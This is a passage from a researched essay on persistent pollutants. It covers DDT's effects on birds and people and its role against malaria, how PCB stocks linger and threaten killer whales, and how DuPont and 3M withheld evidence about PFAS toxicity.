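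Ratcliffe suspected that the shells were thin and checked egg collections. Collectors blow out an egg's contents through a small hole, so a researcher cannot measure the shell's thickness without breaking it. Ratcliffe instead divided each shell's weight by the egg's length times its breadth, a method explained on the nature blog Birds Outside My Window. The result is a good stand-in for thickness. Ratcliffe's follow-up, *Changes attributable to pesticides in egg breakage frequency and eggshell thickness*, put the loss at 19.1 percent in peregrines, 17.2 percent in sparrowhawks and 9.9 percent in golden eagles. In peregrines and sparrowhawks, the loss began in 1946–47, just as DDT was coming into general use.

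The timing was suggestive, but many other things changed after the war. Hickey and Anderson (1968), in *Chlorinated hydrocarbons and eggshell changes in raptorial and fish-eating birds*, found that the eggshells of three declining American birds of prey had thinned by 19 percent or more, starting in 1947, so the same change had occurred on both sides of the Atlantic. They also found that herring gull eggs from five states had thinner shells when they contained more residues of DDT and similar compounds.

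Feeding experiments then tested the cause directly. Burrows and colleagues summarize several:

- Mallards that ate food with 40 ppm of DDE laid eggs that often cracked, and produced 75 percent fewer ducklings.
- American kestrels on 10 ppm laid eggs with shells 25 percent thinner.
- Black ducks on the same dose lost 18 to 29 percent, and screech owls 13 percent.

Other compounds of the same family thinned shells only at nearly poisonous doses, according to Buckley, which helped researchers single out DDE.

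Some bird species were far more sensitive than others. About 1 ppm of DDE in the egg was enough to thin a brown pelican's shells by 10 percent, roughly the point beyond which populations tended to decline. The figure was 8 ppm for Alaskan peregrines and 80 ppm for great blue herons. Pheasants that ate DDT kept laying fertile eggs, and the number of chicks that hatched fell only at doses of 100 ppm or more, so a safety test on pheasants could easily have missed the danger to pelicans.

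Scientists were less sure how DDE thins the shells. Wurster favored the theory that it stimulates liver enzymes that destroy estrogen, a hormone that helps birds store calcium for their eggs. The review *Shell thinning in avian eggs by environmental pollutants* cites a 1970 experiment by Bitman that pointed instead to the shell gland, where DDT inhibited carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that helps make the carbonate in the shell. Later research implicated other processes in the same gland. The museum eggs, the residues in wild eggs and the feeding experiments all support the case against DDE, whichever explanation is right.

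### Silent Spring, the bans and the recovery

Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring* in 1962, five years before Ratcliffe's paper on eggshells. The book described mass deaths of birds after spraying and argued that people were releasing persistent poisons without knowing their long-term effects. The pesticide industry attacked it, but in May 1963 President Kennedy's science advisers recommended phasing out DDT. American use had already peaked in 1959, at 80 million pounds. On June 14, 1972, after a hearing with 125 expert witnesses, the EPA canceled DDT's remaining uses on crops.

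The American ban therefore came about 25 years after the first thin shells. For the first 20 of those years, the evidence was in egg collections, but nobody had thought to measure the shells. This is a problem for the premise that we would know by now if a technology were causing great harm. The thinning began almost as soon as farmers started using DDT, and researchers found it because people had collected eggs as a hobby for generations.

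The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* suggests that scientists noticed DDT's harm early partly because it affected large birds, which many people enjoy watching. PCBs were in production before DDT, but they did their worst damage to seals, which few people apart from fishermen saw regularly.

Bird populations recovered after the bans, which supports the more hopeful claim that people notice harm and fix it. Wurster reports that one osprey colony in Connecticut fell from 200 pairs in 1938 to 12 in 1965. Ospreys are now "relatively plentiful" on eastern Long Island, according to The East Hampton Star. The bald eagle has better national data. Observers counted 417 nesting pairs in the contiguous United States in 1963. The government estimated 9,789 in 2007, when it took the bird off the endangered species list, and about 71,400 in 2019. Some of the growth reflects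 more thorough surveys, and laws against shooting eagles and disturbing their nests also helped. Peregrines had disappeared from the eastern United States, so biologists had to breed them in captivity and release them.

Residues can fall quickly where spraying stops. *Organochlorine pesticide and polychlorinated biphenyl residues in selected fauna* (1977) found that average levels in nine species from a New Jersey salt marsh dropped by 84 to 99 percent between 1967 and 1973, after the county stopped using DDT. But as Wurster pointed out, some of the residue that disappears from a sprayed area has only moved elsewhere. Some soils also retain residues for decades.

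*Continuing Persistence and Biomagnification of DDT and Metabolites* found that DDE was still building up along the food chain in old fruit orchards, but DDT itself was not. The study compared soil, earthworms and robin eggs using fugacity, a measure of how strongly a chemical tends to escape from whatever contains it. Unlike concentration, fugacity allows a fair comparison between soil and fat. For DDE it rose from 30 units in soil to 215 in worms and 1,166 in eggs, while for DDT it stayed at about 2 throughout. *Bioaccumulation and Biomagnification of Polychlorinated Biphenyls and Dichlorodiphenyltrichloroethane in Biota* also found DDE building up in the wildlife of a South China Sea island, at levels that might affect breeding in egrets.

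The insecticides that partly replaced DDT also did harm. Parathion, one of them, breaks down faster than DDT but is far more poisonous when applied. According to Stanford University's account, it killed about 1,600 waterfowl on Texas wheat fields in 1981.

### What DDT does to people

In the short term, DDT is very safe for humans. During the Second World War, armies put powder containing up to 25 percent DDT directly on the skin and clothes of soldiers, prisoners and refugees, and doctors saw very few poisonings, if any. A study of 35 factory workers with 16 to 25 years of heavy exposure found no ill effects. But Burrows and colleagues cautioned in 1979 that cancer might take longer to appear than the roughly 35 years DDT had been in use. The study of factory workers was also far too small to reveal a modest increase in a common disease.

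In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer raised DDT from "possibly" to "probably" carcinogenic to humans. The agency had strong evidence from animals and limited evidence from people, mainly links with non-Hodgkin lymphoma and with cancers of the liver and testicles. Its categories grade the strength of the evidence that a substance can cause cancer, so a substance in a high category may still pose a small risk.

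The agency found no overall link between breast cancer and the DDT in women's blood or fat. But most of the studies had measured DDT in adults, and the age at exposure may matter. Barbara Cohn and colleagues tested this in 2007 using stored blood that California researchers had taken from pregnant women between 1959 and 1967. Among women who were 14 or younger when DDT came into wide use in 1945, those in the top third for DDT were five times as likely to develop breast cancer as those in the bottom third. The study found no association among women who were older in 1945. In 2015 the same researchers reported that daughters whose mothers had the most of one form of DDT in their blood had nearly four times the risk of breast cancer by age 52.

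These are large effects, and they are plausible because breast tissue is developing before birth and during puberty. The stored blood also allowed the researchers to measure each woman's exposure from before she fell ill. But the 2007 result comes from a subgroup within 129 cancer cases, and both findings come from a single group of California families. They are a serious warning that needs confirmation elsewhere. If they are right, the delay is comparable to that of asbestos, since girls exposed in the 1940s would have developed cancer decades later, and the study connecting the two appeared more than sixty years after the exposure.

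Evidence on other effects is weaker or mixed. The European Environment Agency describes a South African study in which mothers in villages sprayed for malaria had a 33 percent greater chance of bearing a son with a urogenital birth defect. It also cites research linking DDT or DDE to miscarriage, premature birth, poorer sperm and slower development in children. Some of these studies conflict with others, and the cause is hard to isolate because people with high levels of DDT often carry other pollutants too.

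### Typhus, malaria and the 500 million lives

DDT became famous in Naples, where typhus broke out in October 1943. Health workers used it to kill the lice that spread the disease, treating 1.3 million people in three weeks, and had the epidemic under control by January 1944. Paul Müller, who had discovered in 1939 that DDT kills insects, won a Nobel Prize in 1948. The speaker who presented the prize praised DDT's persistence as a practical advantage.

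DDT's persistence is an advantage in malaria control. Workers spray it on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after biting, and one treatment lasts 6 to 12 months. A mosquito that picks up the malaria parasite cannot pass it on for about 12 days, so spraying can work even if it doesn't kill every mosquito at once. Suppose 90 percent of mosquitoes normally survive each day, so that about 28 percent live for 12 days. If spraying cuts daily survival to 70 percent, 1.4 percent will live that long, and the number able to spread malaria falls by a factor of twenty.

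Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, had about 2.8 million cases of malaria in 1946. It began a national program of spraying DDT and treated patients, and by 1963 it recorded only 17 cases. The government then stopped routine spraying and relaxed its surveillance. Malaria came back, with about half a million cases in 1969. Sri Lanka returned to DDT, found that mosquitoes had become resistant, and switched to another insecticide, malathion, in the 1970s. The World Health Organization certified the country free of malaria in 2016.

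The number of lives DDT saved worldwide is uncertain. The figure of 500 million comes from a 1970 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which said that DDT had prevented that many malaria deaths in little more than two decades. This cannot be right, because it works out to almost 25 million deaths a year, or about half of all deaths in the world at the time. Malaria probably killed around 3 million people a year before DDT. Preventing all of those deaths for twenty years would have saved 60 million people, and the spraying campaigns largely bypassed tropical Africa, where malaria killed the most people. Buckley's estimate of "millions of lives" is much easier to defend and is still an extraordinary benefit.

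### Did the ban kill millions?

The EPA's 1972 ban on DDT covered its use on crops. It left public-health uses alone and allowed exports, and an American manufacturer went on making DDT for health programs abroad. Some critics of environmental regulation blame Carson and the DDT ban for millions of malaria deaths, but the American ban did not stop malaria programs from using DDT.

The dates don't fit well either. Sri Lanka stopped routine spraying about eight years before the American decision, because it seemed to have beaten malaria. WHO gave up its global eradication campaign in 1969, also before the ban, partly because of resistance. House flies in southern Italy survived DDT as early as 1947, a year after it had worked very well on them. By 1972 more than 200 species of insects and other invertebrates could withstand DDT or other common insecticides. Carson had warned in *Silent Spring*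 that resistance was threatening malaria programs. Heavy farm spraying can breed resistant mosquitoes too, so restricting it may have kept DDT useful for longer.

South Africa is a much better example for the critics. It stopped using DDT against malaria in 1996 and switched to pyrethroids, a newer family of insecticides. *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that spreads malaria very effectively, then returned to the country, resistant to pyrethroids but not to DDT. Serious outbreaks followed, and cases fell after the government went back to DDT. Critics also argue that disapproval from aid donors can work like a ban in poor countries, even where the law permits spraying. Such disapproval may have led to deaths, but its effect is hard to separate from those of resistance, war and underfunded health services, and it is not evidence that the 1972 decision killed millions.

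The South African outbreaks came as governments were negotiating the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent organic pollutants. These are toxic carbon-based chemicals that break down slowly, travel far and build up in living things. The treaty took effect in 2004 with an exception for DDT, which countries may still use against disease-carrying insects if they register, follow WHO guidelines and have no safe, effective and affordable local alternatives.

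That is now DDT's only legal use. Countries sprayed more than 5,000 metric tons a year in the 2000s. India used 82 percent of it and was the last country still producing DDT. Annual use had fallen below 4,000 tons by 2014. Ethiopia, Mozambique and Uganda reportedly stopped because of resistance or changes in policy. Some DDT intended for malaria control has been diverted to local markets for farmers.

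A typical sprayed house receives 64 to 128 grams of DDT a year. Some of it drifts outdoors or leaves with the household dust, and in one South African village researchers found high levels in the soil and in the chickens that families kept for food. The residents seem to have absorbed most of their DDT by eating such animals and through contact with soil, so DDT was biomagnifying in their own yards. The European Environment Agency concludes that people in sprayed homes carry more DDT than those exposed in other ways, and that health programs should look for ways to reduce their exposure while still protecting them from malaria.

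## PCBs: a stock that outlasts production

DDT had to be released to work, so most new contamination ended when people stopped spraying it. Manufacturers sealed most of their PCBs inside machines and expected them to stay there, but the machines could keep leaking after governments ended production. Decades later, many countries still have PCBs in working equipment.

### An insulating oil that hardly burns

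A PCB (polychlorinated biphenyl) molecule has two linked rings of carbon atoms with one to ten chlorine atoms attached. The number and positions of the chlorine atoms vary, which gives 209 variants, and commercial products were mixtures of many of them. Variants with more chlorine dissolve less easily in water and take longer to break down.

Electrical transformers and large capacitors need a liquid that insulates their metal parts and can carry away heat. Mineral oil works but can catch fire when the equipment fails. PCBs hardly burn, tolerate heat and react with few other substances, so insurers and the writers of fire codes favored them for equipment inside buildings. As with asbestos, part of the benefit was fewer fires. Companies also used PCBs in paint, sealants, hydraulic fluid and carbonless copy paper, where they were not sealed in.

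Industrial production of PCBs began in the United States in 1929. Desforges, Hall and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting global killer whale population collapse from PCB pollution*, estimate that the world produced 1 to 1.5 million metric tons between 1930 and 1993, about half of it in the United States. Monsanto was the only major American producer. The true total may be higher, since *Persistent Threats by Persistent Pollutants* gives 1.5 million tons without counting China or the Soviet Union, and notes that some factories did not register all they made.

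### How yearly emissions become a stock

The amount of a chemical in the environment behaves like water in a leaking bathtub. Each year:

change in stock = E − kS

E is the amount emitted that year, S is the stock already in the environment, and k is the rate at which it breaks down, which equals 0.693 divided by the half-life T in years. The stock stops growing when breakdown matches emissions:

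steady stock = E / k = 1.44 × E × T

If emissions are steady, the amount of a chemical in the environment levels off at about ten days' worth of emissions when its half-life is one week, and at more than fourteen years' worth when its half-life is ten years.

Suppose 1,000 tons of a chemical with a ten-year half-life escape every year for fifty years. The stock reaches about 14,000 tons. If all emissions then stop, an eighth of the stock, about 1,750 tons, will remain thirty years later, which is still more than escaped in any single year.

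PCBs did worse than this, because the equipment was still there when production ended. The last column of this table assumes that leaks continue at first at the old rate and then halve every twenty years as owners scrap their machines:

| Years after production stops | Stock if emissions stop at once (tons) | Stock if old equipment keeps leaking (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| 10 | 7,000 | 13,000 |
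| 30 | 1,750 | 8,300 |
| 50 | 440 | 4,600 |

With the leaks, about 60 percent of the stock remains after thirty years, compared with an eighth without them. A government that banned production and checked the environment ten years later would see almost no improvement.

The numbers are invented, but a decline measured in years or decades is realistic. *Spatial and Temporal Trends of Persistent Organic Pollutants across Europe* found that PCB levels in air fell at 31 of 32 monitoring sites, typically halving every 6.2 years. Other researchers have reported halving times of five to ten years at an Arctic station in Svalbard and around fifteen at one in Finland, though the European study found five years at the Finnish station. These halving times reflect dwindling leaks and the movement of PCBs from air into soil and water as well as chemical breakdown, so they are not half-lives in the model's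 sense.

PCBs keep circulating until they settle. Much of the stock probably ends up in northern soils rich in organic matter or in ocean sediment, according to the chemist Crispin Halsall, quoted in Mongabay's *Largely banned industrial chemicals could wipe out killer whales, study warns* (2018).

Substantial PCB emissions continued after production ended, but *Environmental chemistry and ecotoxicology* recounts that government authorities assumed for more than twenty years that no relevant emissions remained. Researchers still could not say exactly where the emissions came from. One source is buildings, where sealants applied between the 1950s and 1970s still give off PCB vapor. *A Scoping Review of Neurotoxic and Behavioral Outcomes* cites studies that found it in the air of American and European schools. *Import, use, and emissions of PCBs in Switzerland from 1930 to 2100* (Glüge, Steinlin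 and colleagues, 2017) models the country's stocks and emissions through the end of this century.

The stock equation has no term for toxicity, so a persistent chemical accumulates whether or not anyone knows it is harmful. Some scientists therefore want regulators to restrict very persistent chemicals for their persistence alone. Scheringer and co-authors argued in 2022 that such chemicals should have no open uses, Food Packaging Forum reports. Such a rule would also keep out some persistent chemicals that would never have hurt anyone.

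### Carried toward the poles

PCBs evaporate slowly from warm soil, water and buildings. Wind carries the vapor until it reaches colder air, where it condenses onto the ground, plants, snow or the sea. In the next warm spell some of it evaporates again and moves on. The vapor can travel in any direction, but PCBs tend to stay longer where it is cold, because a typical PCB becomes roughly three times less volatile with each 10°C drop in temperature. After enough of these moves, a disproportionate share has reached the far north or south. Chemists call this global distillation, or the grasshopper effect.

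PCBs may travel for years. Lightly chlorinated PCBs evaporate more easily and travel farther, while heavier ones settle closer to where they were released. Ocean currents also carry PCBs.

More PCBs fall from the air in the Arctic than at lower latitudes, according to *Canadian Arctic Contaminants and Their Effects on the Maternal Brain and Behaviour*. There they build up through food chains, as DDT does. In the 1980s Éric Dewailly, a public health doctor in Quebec, wanted to compare breast milk from women in the south of the province with milk from an unpolluted place, and chose Inuit communities in the Arctic. The Inuit women lived far from any factory that made or used PCBs, but they ate the meat and fat of seals and whales, and their milk contained about five times as much PCB as the southern women's.

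PCB levels in Arctic animals have not always fallen along with those in the air. Levels in the fat of East Greenland's polar bears rose unexpectedly between 2010 and 2013, ending as high as they had been in 1983. A change in the bears' diet could cause such a rise without any new emissions.

### Dead workers, an unexplained signal and poisoned cooking oil

In the mid-1930s, three workers who handled chlorinated waxes died of liver disease. Their employers used PCBs and chlorinated naphthalenes, which are close relatives of PCBs. The Halowax Corporation, which made the waxes, asked Cecil Drinker of Harvard to investigate. Drinker exposed rats to the vapors for weeks and found liver damage. In 1937 he presented the results at a meeting that representatives of Monsanto and General Electric attended. The evidence didn't isolate the effect of PCBs, because the workers had breathed several compounds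 and the products were themselves mixtures, but it was enough to show that exposure to the vapor needed monitoring.

Monsanto's internal papers, many of which became public through lawsuits, record the same concern. According to a 1937 memo, prolonged exposure to the vapor could poison the whole body. In 1955 Monsanto's medical director wrote that the company knew its PCBs were toxic but had not determined the safe limit. These early papers mostly concern people who worked with the chemicals. Nobody had yet found PCBs in the wider environment.

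Søren Jensen, a Swedish chemist, discovered PCBs in wildlife by accident. In 1964 he began measuring DDT in animals with a gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates a sample into its compounds and records each as a peak. Besides the peaks for DDT, he kept finding others he could not identify. He suspected another pesticide, or something that DDT turned into. But the same peaks appeared in museum feathers from an eagle that had died in 1944, before Sweden used DDT widely. The substance also survived chemical treatment that would have destroyed most pesticides. Jensen took about two years to identify it as PCBs. By the time he announced the discovery in 1966, he had found them in fish, in eagles, and in the hair of his wife and baby daughter.

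Industry had been making PCBs for 37 years. The compounds had presumably been in many of the samples other chemists had tested for DDT, but a chemist looking for DDT had little reason to investigate an unidentified peak. As with the thin eggshells, old museum specimens made it possible to date the contamination later.

Two years later PCBs poisoned people in western Japan. A factory used them as a heating fluid in pipes that ran through tanks of rice oil, and the pipes leaked. The first victims were several hundred thousand chickens, which died early in 1968 after eating feed made with a by-product from the factory, but families went on cooking with the oil for months. About 2,000 people developed Yusho, Japanese for "oil disease", with severe acne, darkened skin, numbness and exhaustion. In 1979 the same kind of leak poisoned about 2,000 people in Taiwan, where the disease is called Yu-Cheng.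 Children born to Taiwanese women who had eaten the oil developed more slowly and scored lower on cognitive tests.

These people swallowed far more PCBs than anyone absorbs from an ordinary diet. Heating had also turned some of the PCBs into dibenzofurans, which are much more toxic and probably did much of the damage, so the poisonings are poor evidence about low doses. *New Thinking on Neurodevelopment* cites a 2001 study of European children whose mothers had only background exposure. The children who had received more PCBs through breast milk scored lower on tests of mental and motor development. The International Agency for Research on Cancer now classes PCBs as carcinogenic to humans, one category above DDT.

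*New Thinking on Neurodevelopment* dates the first recognition of PCBs' toxicity to the two mass poisonings. That is about right for the public, but the companies at the 1937 meeting had heard about the liver damage three decades earlier.

Restrictions came fairly quickly after Jensen's discovery. Monsanto began withdrawing PCBs from open uses in 1970 and stopped making them in 1977. Japan ended production in 1972, and Sweden restricted them at about the same time. The American ban took effect in 1979, 13 years after Jensen's announcement and 42 years after Drinker's experiments. Factories in eastern Europe kept making PCBs into the 1980s, and Russia stopped only in 1993.

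### What remains, and the deadlines of 2025 and 2028

PCBs, like DDT, were among the first twelve chemicals that the Stockholm Convention covered. The treaty bans the production and new uses of PCBs but gives countries time to deal with old equipment. Countries must make "determined efforts" to find, label and remove it from use by 2025, and to manage the waste safely by 2028. The duty to remove equipment covers machines with more than 5 liters of fluid and a PCB content above 0.05 percent. Countries need only "endeavour" to remove smaller or less contaminated items. The waste rule applies above 0.005 percent, or 50 parts per million (ppm) (thresholds quoted in Weber 2025).

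Estimates of the remaining stock are rough. *Persistent Problem* (Melymuk, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2022) puts it at more than 10 million metric tons of PCB-containing material, mostly in countries that lack the means to handle it. *Reviewing the relevance of dioxin and PCB sources for food* cites an inventory of 14 million tons of contaminated equipment and oil. Both figures far exceed the 1 to 1.5 million tons of PCBs ever made because they include the metal casings and all the mineral oil contaminated by small amounts of PCBs. According to a 2016 UN assessment cited by Desforges and colleagues, more than 80 percent of the stocks had yet to be destroyed.

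Destroying the 14 million tons would cost between $14 billion and $70 billion, at $1,000 to $5,000 a ton. The main international fund for such work had less than $1 billion for all persistent organic pollutants in the funding period the same review examined. People in some countries sell old transformers for their metal and reuse the oil in welding, car underbody coatings and skin creams.

Countries as a group have almost certainly missed the 2025 goal. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), citing the UN Environment Programme, reported that when they met in Geneva in April 2025, both goals seemed "out of reach" and only 30 percent of countries were on track. Three years earlier, Melymuk and colleagues had put the share at no more than 30 percent. On December 16, 2025, two weeks before the deadline, a UN official was still presenting options for national plans in a webinar (Harte, 2025, *Activity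 Options for Action Plans on the Management and Elimination of PCBs*).

Many governments do not know what PCBs they have. About 42 percent of those reporting to the treaty have only partial or preliminary inventories, according to Environmental Health News' *PCB pollution*, and most inventories leave out paint and sealants. Of the 23 countries that manage their PCBs soundly, 20 are rich. A country that has tried and failed may not be in breach of the treaty, which requires only that countries make efforts. The parties can also review the 2028 deadline, and their next conference, in April 2027, is the last regular one before it.

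The treaty has done some good. Levels of many persistent pollutants are falling or steady worldwide, and *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances* reports that PCB emissions fell by more than 60 percent between 2001 and 2020. But most of the remaining PCBs are where money and equipment are scarcest, so the rest of the work may well go more slowly.

### The killer whale projection

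Killer whales live for decades, feed at the top of long food chains, and store the PCBs they eat in their blubber. Some carry 1,300 ppm of PCBs in their fat, 26 times the concentration at which a liquid counts as PCB waste under the treaty.

A female passes part of this load to her calf, through the placenta and then in her milk, so a whale born today starts life with PCBs that its mother absorbed years ago. Females therefore usually carry less than males. In some of the most contaminated populations they don't, which suggests that females there are failing to raise calves.

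Desforges and colleagues asked what this will do to whale numbers over the next hundred years. They gathered PCB measurements from more than 350 whales and sorted 19 populations into seven groups by exposure. Their computer model follows individual whales as they are born, take in PCBs from milk and prey, breed and die. In the model, calves are less likely to survive if their mother has more PCBs, and whales with more PCBs have weaker immune systems and die of disease more often.

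Without PCBs, the simulated population grew by 141 percent in a century. The least exposed group, which included whales off Alaska and Antarctica, still roughly doubled. Populations with more than about 40 ppm of PCBs in their blubber shrank. Of the 19 populations, two stagnated and eight were at high risk of collapse, including those off Japan, Brazil, Britain and the Strait of Gibraltar.

This result is a share of populations rather than of individual whales, and the threatened populations are small, so headlines about half the world's killer whales are a misreading. Desforges and colleagues list sizes for four of the eight high-risk populations, and those four total fewer than 700 whales. The low-risk populations of known size total more than 12,000. Even allowing for uncounted populations, the model does not predict that most killer whales will disappear.

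Witting (2019) challenged it in *Rebuttal against Desforges et al. (2018)*, denying in the subtitle that there is any evidence of a global collapse. In *Response to L. Witting*, Desforges, Hall and colleagues (2019) maintained that PCBs are still a major risk to the species worldwide.

One weakness of the modeling is that its links between dose and death come partly from other animals, including mice, because nobody can give killer whales measured doses of PCBs. An outside expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* found the modeling reasonable but noted that some studies of fish had not found the expected loss of fertility. Killer whales also face pressures other than PCBs. For the Southern Residents, an endangered group that eats salmon off Canada and the United States, *Evaluating anthropogenic threats to endangered killer whales to inform effective recovery plans* calculated that the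 supply of salmon affects population growth more than PCBs do. Even so, the highest PCB levels in that model raised calf deaths from about 7 to 50 percent, enough to turn slight growth into decline.

The projection is hardest to reconcile with the Bigg's killer whales of the northeast Pacific, which hunt seals and other mammals and carry 10 to 20 times as much PCB as fish-eating whales on the same coast. Their numbers along the coast have grown for decades as seal populations recovered from hunting, whereas the model predicts complete collapse. PCBs may be slowing that growth, but the model seems to overestimate the harm to this population or underestimate how much plentiful food can offset it.

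For Norway, by contrast, the projection may be too optimistic. It put Norwegian killer whales in the safest group, using an estimate of 10 ppm for adult females. *Preying on seals pushes killer whales from Norway above pollution effects thresholds* measured two females that eat seals and found 22 and 107 ppm. The second figure would put a population in a group that the model predicts will collapse. Two whales are a very small sample, and Norwegian killer whales do have healthy calves, but the result shows that a population's average can hide much higher levels in members that eat differently.

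Europe's most polluted orca groups look much more like the projection. *PCB pollution continues to impact populations of orcas and other dolphins* reports that between 1999 and 2011, the 36 orcas near Gibraltar produced only five calves that survived their first year. A group of nine off Scotland and Ireland had no known calves in 19 years of observation. According to the study, the declines cannot be directly linked to PCBs, and such small groups could decline for other reasons. In January 2016 one of the nine, a female known as Lulu, washed up dead on the Scottish island of Tiree after becoming entangled in fishing rope. Her blubber contained 957 ppm of PCBs, and her ovaries showed no sign that she had ever bred, though she was at least 20 years old.

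## PFAS: evidence held by the makers, and replacement by relatives

Monsanto's early evidence about PCBs mostly concerned people who worked with them. By the mid-1980s the makers of PFAS had more evidence: animal experiments, workers' blood tests, a record of births and, in DuPont's case, samples of local tap water that contained the chemical. Most of this stayed in company files until a West Virginia farmer sued DuPont over his dying cattle. The companies later gave up the two best-known PFAS, but replaced them with close relatives that are now turning up in water too.

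### The carbon-fluorine bond

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) contain carbon atoms on which fluorine has replaced hydrogen. The carbon-fluorine bond is one of the strongest in organic chemistry (European Commission, *PFAS pollution*). Breaking it takes nearly 50% more energy than breaking the carbon-chlorine bonds in DDT and PCBs. Fluorine atoms also pack closely around the carbon chain and shield it from chemical attack. Living things make hardly any fluorinated compounds, so few microbes have evolved enzymes that can break them down.

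Many PFAS break down only partly in the environment. The fluorinated part of the molecule survives, so a carpet coating can slowly turn into a smaller, more mobile PFAS.

PFOA and PFOS are chains of eight carbon atoms. Each has a fluorinated tail that repels water and grease and an acid group at the other end that mixes with water, so they work like very durable detergents. The American company 3M made both. It used PFOS and related compounds in Scotchgard fabric protector and firefighting foam, and sold PFOA to DuPont, which called it C8 and used it to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. Teflon is also a PFAS, but its molecules are so large that they pass through the gut unabsorbed.

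PFOA and PFOS bind to proteins in the blood and liver rather than dissolving in fat as DDT and PCBs do, and the kidneys reabsorb much of what they filter out. Researchers measured how slowly these chemicals leave the body in residents of Ronneby, a Swedish town where firefighting foam had contaminated the water of a third of households until 2013. *PFAS Environmental Pollution and Antioxidant Responses* gives the median half-lives as 2.7 years for PFOA, 3.5 for PFOS and 5.5 for PFHxS, a six-carbon relative.

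The half-life of PFOA is about eight days in male rats and shorter in females. By the stock equation used above for PCBs, a steady daily intake therefore builds up to about 12 days' worth in a male rat and 1,400 days' worth in a person. At the same daily dose per kilogram of body weight, a person ends up with more than a hundred times as much PFOA per kilogram as a male rat, so a dose that looks safe in rats may not be safe for people.

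Counts of PFAS vary with the definition. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU approach to PFAS* (2026) reports about 10,000 known PFAS and says that companies make and use more than 1,400 of them. Most health research on PFAS concerns PFOA and PFOS.

### What DuPont and 3M had in their files

*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) analyzed 39 industry documents from 1961 to 2006 that the lawyer Robert Bilott had obtained through lawsuits. In the earliest, Dorothy Hood, DuPont's chief of toxicology, reported that chemicals used to disperse Teflon enlarged rats' livers even at low doses. She advised staff to handle them "with extreme care" and keep them off the skin. By 1970 DuPont's Haskell Laboratory had found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested." In 1979 the laboratory reported that two dogs had died two days after a single dose.

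A dose that kills a dog in two days is weak evidence about the effects of traces in drinking water, but DuPont also had signs of possible harm in its workers. In 1978 a company doctor, Y. L. Power, reviewed the records of 31 employees exposed to C8 and was "disturbed" that about 60 percent had borderline high results on liver tests. Power also found high liver enzymes nearly four times as often in employees who worked close to Teflon as in those who worked elsewhere. DuPont had two laboratories check the samples, and their results followed the same trend, but the laboratories defined "normal" differently. DuPont adopted the more permissive range and reported internally that it had no conclusive evidence of a health problem.

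The companies then surveyed pregnancies among exposed workers, and DuPont's results covered eight. One baby had eye defects and a single nostril, another had eye and tear duct defects, and a third had PFAS in the umbilical cord blood. In 1981 researchers also attributed eye changes in rat fetuses to C8. DuPont moved women away from the chemical but presented this as a precaution. A set of prepared answers for employees read, "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont."

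Eight births are too few to settle the question. If 3 percent of all babies have a serious defect of some kind, two or more in eight will have one by chance about 2 percent of the time. Two eye defects are much less likely than that, and they matched the finding in rats. But R. E. Staples, a DuPont toxicologist who had worked on the 1981 rat study, published another in 1984 that found no such defects, and later reviewers attributed the defects in the first study to the way technicians had cut the specimens. A larger study of the workers' children might have given an answer, but only the companies knew which women to ask.

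Uncertainty about the cause does not excuse DuPont's failure to publish the birth results, tell the women about them or report them to the EPA. American law by then required companies to report evidence of substantial risk. In 1984 DuPont staff collected tap water from towns near the plant and found C8 in it. Residents of one of those towns, Lubeck, learned of it in 2000, when their water utility told them and passed on DuPont's assurance that its own exposure guidelines protected them. Between 1984 and 2000, DuPont's scientists linked C8 to testicular tumors in rats, and 3M told DuPont of a possible increase in prostate cancer at one of its plants. By 1994 an internal DuPont report had recommended looking for less toxic replacements.

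Gaber and colleagues conclude that the companies knew PFAS were toxic forty years before the public health community did. That is fair for human disease, which outsiders established only around 2011, but it overstates the gap for animals. Their own paper notes that other researchers published evidence of liver damage in the 1980s, and that some warned PFOA might be a severe health risk. The companies also did not hide everything. In 1980, 3M's medical director published the finding that fluorochemicals stayed in workers' blood, and added that they had done no harm. The 39 documents are a small collection assembled by a lawyer for the victims, so they are good evidence of what the companies knew and kept back but weaker evidence of how they usually behaved.

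Gaber and colleagues found more evidence in the files of companies staying silent than of companies trying to manufacture doubt. The premise that we would know of a great harm by now assumes that everyone has the same information, but some people knew about C8 while those drinking it did not. AI developers likewise hold much of the evidence about their own systems.

### Clues from outside, and how lawsuits opened the files

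In 1968 Donald Taves, a researcher at the University of Rochester, was measuring fluoride in human blood when he found that some of the fluorine was bound to organic molecules. By the mid-1970s Taves and two colleagues had evidence that the organic compound resembled PFOA, and they suspected that it came from consumer products. One of the colleagues, Warren Guy, telephoned 3M in 1975 to ask about it. According to a company memo that Minnesota's attorney general later made public, 3M's staff pleaded ignorance. Company chemists then concluded that the substance was probably PFOS, but 3M did not tell Guy and Taves.

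Two decades later another 3M chemist, Kris Hansen, found PFOS in blood from ordinary blood banks. 3M also arranged tests of stored blood taken from American military recruits around 1950, before it sold many PFAS products, and these found no detectable PFOS. The old blood allowed a comparison with earlier levels, as museum eggshells and feathers had in the cases of DDT and PCBs. 3M informed the EPA in 1998 and announced in May 2000 that it would stop making PFOS. In 2001, about fifty years after PFOS production began, John Giesy and Kurunthachalam Kannan published a survey that found PFOS in wildlife from many parts of the world, including polar bears in the Arctic and albatrosses in the North Pacific.

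The health studies became public through a lawsuit. Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose cattle were dying beside a creek that drained a DuPont landfill, sued the company in 1998. Bilott, Tennant's lawyer, found a mention of C8 in the company's papers and asked for everything DuPont had on it. The company resisted, a court ordered it to comply, and Bilott received about 110,000 pages. The case established that DuPont had dumped more than 7,100 tons of sludge containing PFOA. Bilott sent the main evidence to the EPA in 2001 and then sued on behalf of people whose drinking water contained C8.

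In 2005 DuPont paid $10.25 million in penalties for failing to report what it knew, and agreed to spend about $6 million on environmental projects. The penalty was the largest of its kind at the time. Gaber and colleagues point out that the total was less than 2 percent of the $1 billion a year DuPont took in from products made with C8.

### The health evidence

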